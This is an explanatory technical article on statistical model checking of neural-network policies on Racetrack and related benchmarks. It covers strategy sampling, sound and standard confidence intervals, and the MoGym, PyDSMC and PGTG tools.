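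Hartmanns and Klauck also propose, but have not tested, a way to make sampling depend less on luck. If the program could estimate how far a state is from the goal, it could sample strategies for short sections of the track and combine them, working backwards from the goal. In the example with 20 decisions, a sampled strategy for either half would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of being good, so the program could find a good one for each half with a few hundred thousand samples.

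### What the three probabilities mean

The exact result is the highest goal probability that any policy can achieve in the model, up to a small numerical error. On Maze, for example, the optimum is 0.968, so every policy fails in at least about 3% of runs. Computing the exact result requires the probability of every transition, while sampling and learning only require a simulator that draws the next state.

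Deep statistical model checking measures how good one particular network is. The 0.000 on Barto-big shows that this network is useless on that track, but does not show whether another network could drive it.

The goal probability found by sampling strategies is a lower bound on the optimum, apart from statistical error. If a sampled strategy reaches the goal with probability 0.35, the optimum is at least 0.35, but a strategy outside the sample may do better. A trained network's goal probability is a lower bound for the same reason, and often a much higher one. On Barto-small, the network gave a lower bound of about 0.98, while ten million sampled strategies gave only 0.43.

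Sampled strategies are therefore a weak benchmark. A network that reached the goal in half of its runs on Barto-medium-small would succeed more than 20 times as often as the best sampled strategy, but its success rate would still be about 50 percentage points below the optimum.

The methods also represent their policies differently. mcsta can write out the action for every state, which may produce millions of entries. A network consists of its weights, and a sampled strategy is a single integer that only works with the hash function. An engineer cannot tell from any of these why the car brakes or turns at a given point. Hartmanns and Klauck suggest converting policies into small, readable decision trees. Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns later did this for sampled strategies in *Digging for Decision Trees* (2024), using a model of a mine for which exact checking was infeasible.

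### Keeping the best of many noisy estimates

Choosing the strategy with the highest estimate introduces the same kind of bias as stopping training after a lucky estimate. Suppose a program simulates 1,000 strategies 100 times each, and every strategy has a true goal probability of 0.30. Each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.046, and the highest of the 1,000 will typically be about 0.45. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around that estimate would run from about 0.35 to 0.55 and exclude the true value.

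Because the remaining strategies get more runs in each round, the halving search reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. modes therefore uses the search results only to choose a strategy and then estimates that strategy's goal probability from new runs. In the example, the new estimate would be close to 0.30, and an ordinary confidence interval would be valid.

The new runs cannot correct a poor choice of strategy. If the search discarded a strategy with a goal probability of 0.50 after an unlucky first run, the final estimate will be for a worse strategy. That estimate is still a valid lower bound on the optimum, but a weaker one than the discarded strategy could have given.

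### Several objectives at once

Drivers often have to balance several objectives, such as avoiding crashes and arriving quickly. There may be no single best strategy, so the useful answer is the Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without making another worse. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) extends the sampling method to find such trade-offs.

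The program simulates each strategy and measures all the objectives in the same runs. With two objectives, the confidence intervals form a rectangle around the strategy's estimated results. The program takes the least favourable corner of each rectangle and connects the best of these corners. Points on the connecting lines are also achievable, because a driver can choose between two strategies at random before setting off. This gives a cautious estimate of the Pareto front, and better trade-offs may exist.

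This estimate involves many strategies, so the program uses the union bound to keep all their confidence intervals correct at once. It again uses new runs after the search. With a total error chance of 10%, 100 remaining strategies and two objectives, each interval can have an error chance of at most 0.1/200 = 0.0005.

D'Argenio and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of model, including Racetrack maps such as Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring. They gave Racetrack two objectives by adding rewards from Puddle World, another test problem in reinforcement learning. The main experiments did not include neural networks.

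Sampling was much faster than exact checking on the larger Racetrack models. For a version of Ring with 28 million states, exact checking took 52 minutes and sampling took 8 to 16 seconds. For a version of Barto-big with 59 million states, exact checking did not finish within an hour, while sampling took at most 20 seconds.

The sampled fronts were often poor, however. D'Argenio and colleagues measured the factor by which a sampled front would have to improve to cover the exact one, so a factor of 1 is perfect. On the smallest version of Barto-big, the best result was 1.19. On every version of Barto-small and Ring with a known exact front, the factor was infinite. The factor is infinite when the exact front includes a value of zero for something the driver should minimise, such as a penalty, and no sampled strategy reaches zero, even if the best one comes as close as 0.01. An infinite factor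 means that the samples missed part of the front, but it doesn't measure by how much.

The experiments also suggest that, when the number of runs is limited, trying many strategies usually works better than measuring a few precisely. Across all the models, starting with 3,333 strategies and 30 runs each usually gave better results than starting with 100 strategies and 1,000 runs each. The most successful search method replaced discarded strategies with new ones instead of giving all the remaining runs to the strategies it kept.

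## From Racetrack to other models and to environments without a formal model

The standard objection to deep statistical model checking is that it needs an executable formal model, which most reinforcement learning tasks lack. Researchers usually train networks in an environment, such as an Atari game or a simulated robot. The environment is a program that receives an action and returns the resulting situation and a reward. It can sample a next state but, unlike a JANI file, it does not list the possible next states with their probabilities.

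The Saarland group has answered the objection with two tools. MoGym, released in 2022, turns formal models into training environments, so anyone with a formal model can use it to both train and check a network. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) applies statistical model checking to ordinary environments without a formal model.

### MoGym: training and checking on a JANI model

MoGym starts from a JANI model and a reach-avoid objective, which requires the agent to reach a goal while avoiding certain bad states. On Racetrack, the objective is to reach the goal line without crashing. The toolbox has three parts:

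- Momba Gym turns the model into a training environment. It uses Momba, a Python package for working with JANI models, and follows the interface of OpenAI Gym, which *Gymnasium* (2024) describes as the de facto standard for deep reinforcement learning. Existing training programs can therefore use the model without changes.
- The DSMC API is a small set of Python functions that hand a trained controller to the statistical model checker modes and return the estimated probability of meeting the objective.
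- The later version of modes from the second section carries out the simulation. It accepts layered networks of any size with any activation functions, while other controllers run more slowly as Python functions.

For both training and checking, the user chooses which automaton the network controls and which variables it observes. The network can observe only the global variables, the global variables and those of its own automaton, or all variables in the model.

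The user also sets rewards for reaching the goal, reaching a bad state, choosing an unavailable action, and taking any other step. The reward for choosing an unavailable action discourages stalling.

The developers tested MoGym with deep Q-learning on Racetrack and on three models from a public collection for verification tools. In the first, a car crosses a city with traffic lights. In the second, elevators that sometimes fall to a lower floor carry coins to a given level. In the third, devices on a FireWire connection elect a leader. The table gives the best network's probability of reaching the goal in each case and the optimum from the exact model checker mcsta.

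| Model | Training time on a laptop | Best network | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | about 1 minute | 86.57% | 86.45% |
| Racetrack | about 22 minutes | 97.30% | 99.99% |
| Elevators | training failed | – | – |
| FireWire | training failed | – | – |

The estimated probability for the city-driving network is higher than the optimum of 86.45%, which no policy can exceed. The estimate is therefore at least 0.12 percentage points too high, well within the error bound of one point. This error is detectable only because the optimum is known. Choosing the best of several nearly optimal networks makes such an overestimate more likely.

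The developers also saved the network after every 1,000 training episodes and estimated its goal probability. On both successful models, the return settled late in training, but the goal probability kept fluctuating. On Racetrack, it ranged from nearly optimal to about 20%, so an engineer who relied on the stable return could have picked a network that fails in about four runs out of five.

On the elevator and FireWire models, the agent sometimes reached the goal during training, but the network did not generalise from these successes. The developers suspect that the cause is the actions, which in these models exist mainly to coordinate the automata, because deep reinforcement learning is known to do badly when there are many actions. Another possible cause is that the networks received only the global variables, the default setting, which may have left out information they needed. MoGym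 can load any MDP in JANI format, but a standard learning algorithm may not be able to solve it.

### PyDSMC: sampling an environment without a model

PyDSMC is a Python package for tasks that exist only as simulation programs, which MoGym does not support. It works with any environment that follows the interface of Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym.

An environment needs only two functions to follow this interface. The function *reset* starts a new run, and *step* carries out an action and returns the new observation, the reward, and whether the run has ended. PyDSMC simulates a complete run by calling *reset* once and then calling *step* with the network's next action until the run ends.

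The user specifies a property as a function that takes a complete run and returns a number. To estimate a crash probability, the function could return 1 if the last reward was −100 and 0 otherwise. PyDSMC also has ready-made properties for the return, the length of a run and the goal probability. It either samples runs until the estimate is as precise as the user requested, or stops after a given time or number of runs and reports the precision achieved.

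This approach still produces an estimate with a confidence interval, the main output of deep statistical model checking, but the engineer cannot compare it with a computed optimum because mcsta needs the transition probabilities. If a network reaches the goal in 84% of runs, the engineer cannot tell how many of the failures were avoidable.

Probability maps also become harder to produce. In the standard interface, *reset* determines where a run begins, so PyDSMC estimates an average over the environment's own starting states. To colour a map cell by cell, the engineer needs an environment with an added option to set the agent's starting position.

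Errors in the rules are also harder to find without a formal model. A JANI file states the rules in a compact form that other people and other model checkers can examine, while a large simulator's rules may be spread over thousands of lines of code.

### Training curves compared with separate evaluation runs

In the earlier studies, a rising return concealed areas of the track where the policy performed poorly. Gros and colleagues used PyDSMC to examine the more basic question of whether the training curve shows the correct return. They used proximal policy optimisation to train networks on Racetrack and on MinigridSafe, a version of MiniGrid for safety research. After every learning step, they simulated separate evaluation runs in which the network neither explored nor learned.

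The training and evaluation curves each lay mostly outside the other's 95% interval, and they peaked at different times. Engineers usually keep the network from the peak of the training curve, but on both tasks this network had a substantially lower return in the evaluation runs than the best network from the same training run.

Part of the gap between the two networks may be luck, since the best evaluation result is the highest of many noisy estimates. This objection applies less to the gap between the curves, which appeared through most of training.

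Gros and colleagues name three reasons why the curves differ:

- The agent explores during training. If 5% of its actions are random, about 64% of 20-step runs contain at least one random action, and on a narrow track one can be enough for a crash.
- Each point on the curve rests on a limited number of runs.
- The network changes while those runs are being collected, so their average does not describe any single network.

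Many papers repeat training with several random seeds and plot the average with a 95% interval. Gros and colleagues did this with ten seeds on MinigridSafe and Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The average training curve differed significantly from both the average evaluation result and the best seed's evaluation result.

An interval over seeds would be hard to apply to a particular network even if the training returns were accurate. For example, if five of ten networks have a return of 90 and five have a return of 10, the average is 50, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 80 that contains none of the ten returns. Some papers plot the lowest and highest return instead, but on Racetrack and MinigridSafe, Gros and colleagues found that this range was uninformative about the networks' actual performance.

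In a footnote, they add that they specifically looked for cases in which the training curve would have been good enough, and that these were rare. In some of them the two curves almost coincided, and in others the network at the peak of the training curve was about as good as the best one. The paper gives no count and plots curves for only three tasks, so it does not show how often the training curve would mislead an engineer. It argues that nobody can recognise the harmless cases without doing the evaluation.

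Evaluating after every learning step takes a lot of computation. According to the notes for an early version of PyDSMC, repeating these experiments from scratch would take at least a week on a standard machine. PyDSMC's current documentation recommends evaluating periodically during training, which takes much less computation but can miss a good network between two evaluations.

### Standard and sound confidence intervals

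PyDSMC offers both sound and standard statistical methods. With an error chance κ of 5%, the intervals from a sound method contain the true value in at least 95% of analyses, whatever that value is. The standard methods reach 95% only on average over the possible values, and for some values the rate is much lower. PyDSMC uses the standard methods by default.

The most common standard method is the normal interval. For k runs with average p̂ and standard deviation s, the 95% interval is

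p̂ ± 1.96 · s/√k.

This formula fails when every run has the same outcome. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent crosses a MiniGrid room with three moving obstacles. The estimated collision probability met PyDSMC's precision requirement after 1,000 runs, and the reported interval was [0, 0] after rounding. If none of 1,000 runs ends in a collision, p̂ and s are both zero, and the normal interval is exactly [0, 0], which would mean that there is no risk of collision.

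The Clopper-Pearson interval, a sound method for probabilities, avoids this mistake. Its upper limit is the collision probability at which so few collisions would occur with a probability of only κ/2, which is 2.5% here. With no collisions in 1,000 runs, the upper limit p satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025,

so p ≈ 0.0037. The agent could therefore collide about once in 270 runs, and the data would still be compatible with that.

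The normal interval would miss the true value fairly often. If the true collision probability were 0.001, 1,000 runs would contain no collision with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least that share of the supposed 95% intervals would be wrong. The estimate of zero would still be within the requested 0.025 of the true value, but the interval would make it look far more precise.

The actual experiment continued past 1,000 runs because PyDSMC was measuring several properties at once, and estimating the return took about 249,000 runs. If none of those runs contained a collision, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the collision probability would be about 0.000015. The agent therefore probably avoids the obstacles, but the evidence is the large number of runs, not the interval of [0, 0].

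It avoids them but is not a good agent. It reached the goal in only 49% of runs, and the average run lasted 112 of the 144 steps allowed. The reward for reaching the goal after n steps is 1 − 0.9n/144, and the average undiscounted return was 0.25. If no run ended in a collision, successful runs took about 78 steps on average. The overall average would then be about 112 steps if every other run lasted 144. This matches the reported average, so practically every failure lasted until the limit. Gros and colleagues conclude that the agent often stands still, much like the Racetrack networks that idled instead of risking a crash.

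Clopper-Pearson took about twice as many runs as normal intervals in the experiments. PyDSMC fixes the number of runs in advance for the worst case, a probability of 0.5, which probably explains much of the difference. By the normal approximation, an error of at most 0.025 takes about 1,540 runs at a probability of 0.5 but only about 830 at 0.84. Doubling the simulation time is a minor drawback when a single network has to pass a safety test, but a larger one when the analysis runs repeatedly during training.

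The choice of sound method depends on the property and on how the user sets the precision:

| Property | Fixed number of runs | Absolute error bound | Relative error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Clopper-Pearson | Clopper-Pearson | EBStop |
| Average of a quantity with known limits | DKW | Hoeffding's inequality | EBStop |
| Average of a quantity without known limits | none | none | none |

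EBStop checks after every run whether it can stop, using an estimate of how much the results vary. DKW, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, bounds the error in the whole distribution of results and uses that bound to derive an interval for the average.

The last row is empty because no finite sample can rule out a rare, enormous value. If one run in a million had a return of minus one billion, it would lower the average by 1,000, but 10,000 runs would almost certainly not include it. The paper assumes no limits on the returns of simulated robots such as Half Cheetah, so PyDSMC has only standard methods for them.

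Users also have to set κ correctly. It is the probability that the true average lies outside the interval, but a comment in the documentation describes it as the probability that the average lies inside. A user who followed the comment and entered 0.95 would get intervals designed to contain the true average in only 5% of analyses.

### ProcGrid Traffic Gym

The earlier extensions of Racetrack, described in Perspicuous Computing's *Racetrack Variants*, are all written in JANI. The newest version, ProcGrid Traffic Gym (PGTG), is a Gymnasium environment, so it needs a tool like PyDSMC. In *PGTG*, Meyer, Kuntz and colleagues (2026) present it as a benchmark for exploration, safety and generalisation in reinforcement learning.

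The driver still chooses among nine accelerations and has to brake in time for bends, but PGTG changes the task in several ways:

- The program assembles a new map from straight roads, turns, crossings and dead ends, each on a tile of 9 by 9 squares. It marks the shortest route, so the driver does not have to find one.
- The network sees only part of the map, either the tile the car is on or a window around the car.
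- Ice can send the car in a random direction, and sand can stop it. Broken road can cause a flat tyre, which resets the car's velocity to zero at every step until the end of the run.
- Other cars keep to the right lane, move one square per step and turn at random at crossings. Traffic lights can also be added.
- The driver receives rewards for subgoals along the route, not only for reaching the end.

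The subgoals let an untrained car earn rewards before it first reaches the goal. Meyer and colleagues point out that this lets researchers study safety separately from exploration.

In the PyDSMC experiments, a network trained with deep Q-learning reached the goal with probability 0.84 and crashed into a wall with probability 0.08. The remaining 8% of runs most likely reached the limit of 100 steps. PyDSMC needed 1,000 runs to estimate each probability to within 0.025, and the complete analysis took about two minutes.

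The goal probability of 0.84 is an average over randomly generated tracks, so the network may always fail on some of them. An engineer could look for such tracks by choosing a few and running many simulations on each. The figure is also not comparable with results on Barto-big or Ring, where the car drives on the same track in every run and the network has information about the whole track.

The return estimates for this network have a separate problem. In the authors' copy of the PyDSMC paper, the stated limits for the undiscounted return are −100 and 150, but the reported average is 208.79, which is impossible under those limits. The rewards listed in the same paper explain the discrepancy, because the subgoals are worth 100 in total and the goal line another 150, so a perfect run has a return of 250. With this maximum, the reported average is plausible, since 0.84 · 250 − 0.08 · 100 =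 202, and subgoals reached in unsuccessful runs can account for the rest.

Limits on the score matter because a sound method has to allow for results missing from the sample. In the paper's experiment on the Atari game Breakout, the average score over 10,000 games was 25.81, and the DKW interval ran from 24.84 to 37.54. For this number of games, the method must allow for the possibility that about 1.36% of the probability belongs to the maximum score of 864 instead of the lowest scores in the sample. That would raise the average by 0.0136 · 864 ≈ 11.7, which accounts for the interval's upper end. If the user had entered a maximum of 400, the upper end would have been only about 31, and the guarantee would not have covered scores above 400.

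The same applies to PGTG. The limits of −100 and 150 give a range of 250, but the listed rewards give a range of 350. Hoeffding's inequality requires a number of runs proportional to the square of the range. For an error of at most 5 with 95% confidence, that is 4,612 runs for a range of 250 and 9,038 for a range of 350, so anyone who used the narrower range would stop after about half the necessary runs. EBStop, which produced the interval for PGTG, depends less strongly on the range, but its guarantee also assumes that every result lies within the limits.

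If the analysis used the stated limits, the reported interval of 203.56 to 214.0 is therefore not guaranteed, although it is probably accurate. EBStop used about 23,000 runs, while a normal interval of the same width would have taken only about 1,340. With 23,000 runs, a normal interval would extend only about 1.3 in each direction, compared with 5.2 for the reported one. A sound method can thus require a much larger increase in runs for returns than the factor of two for probabilities, and one wrong limit can remove the guarantee that the extra runs were meant to provide.

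Users can guard against this by deriving the limits from the reward rules and then comparing them with the sampled returns, which PyDSMC can store. A return outside the limits proves that they are wrong, but they may still be wrong even if every sampled return falls inside them. If in doubt, it is safer to set the limits too wide, which requires more runs but keeps the guarantee valid.
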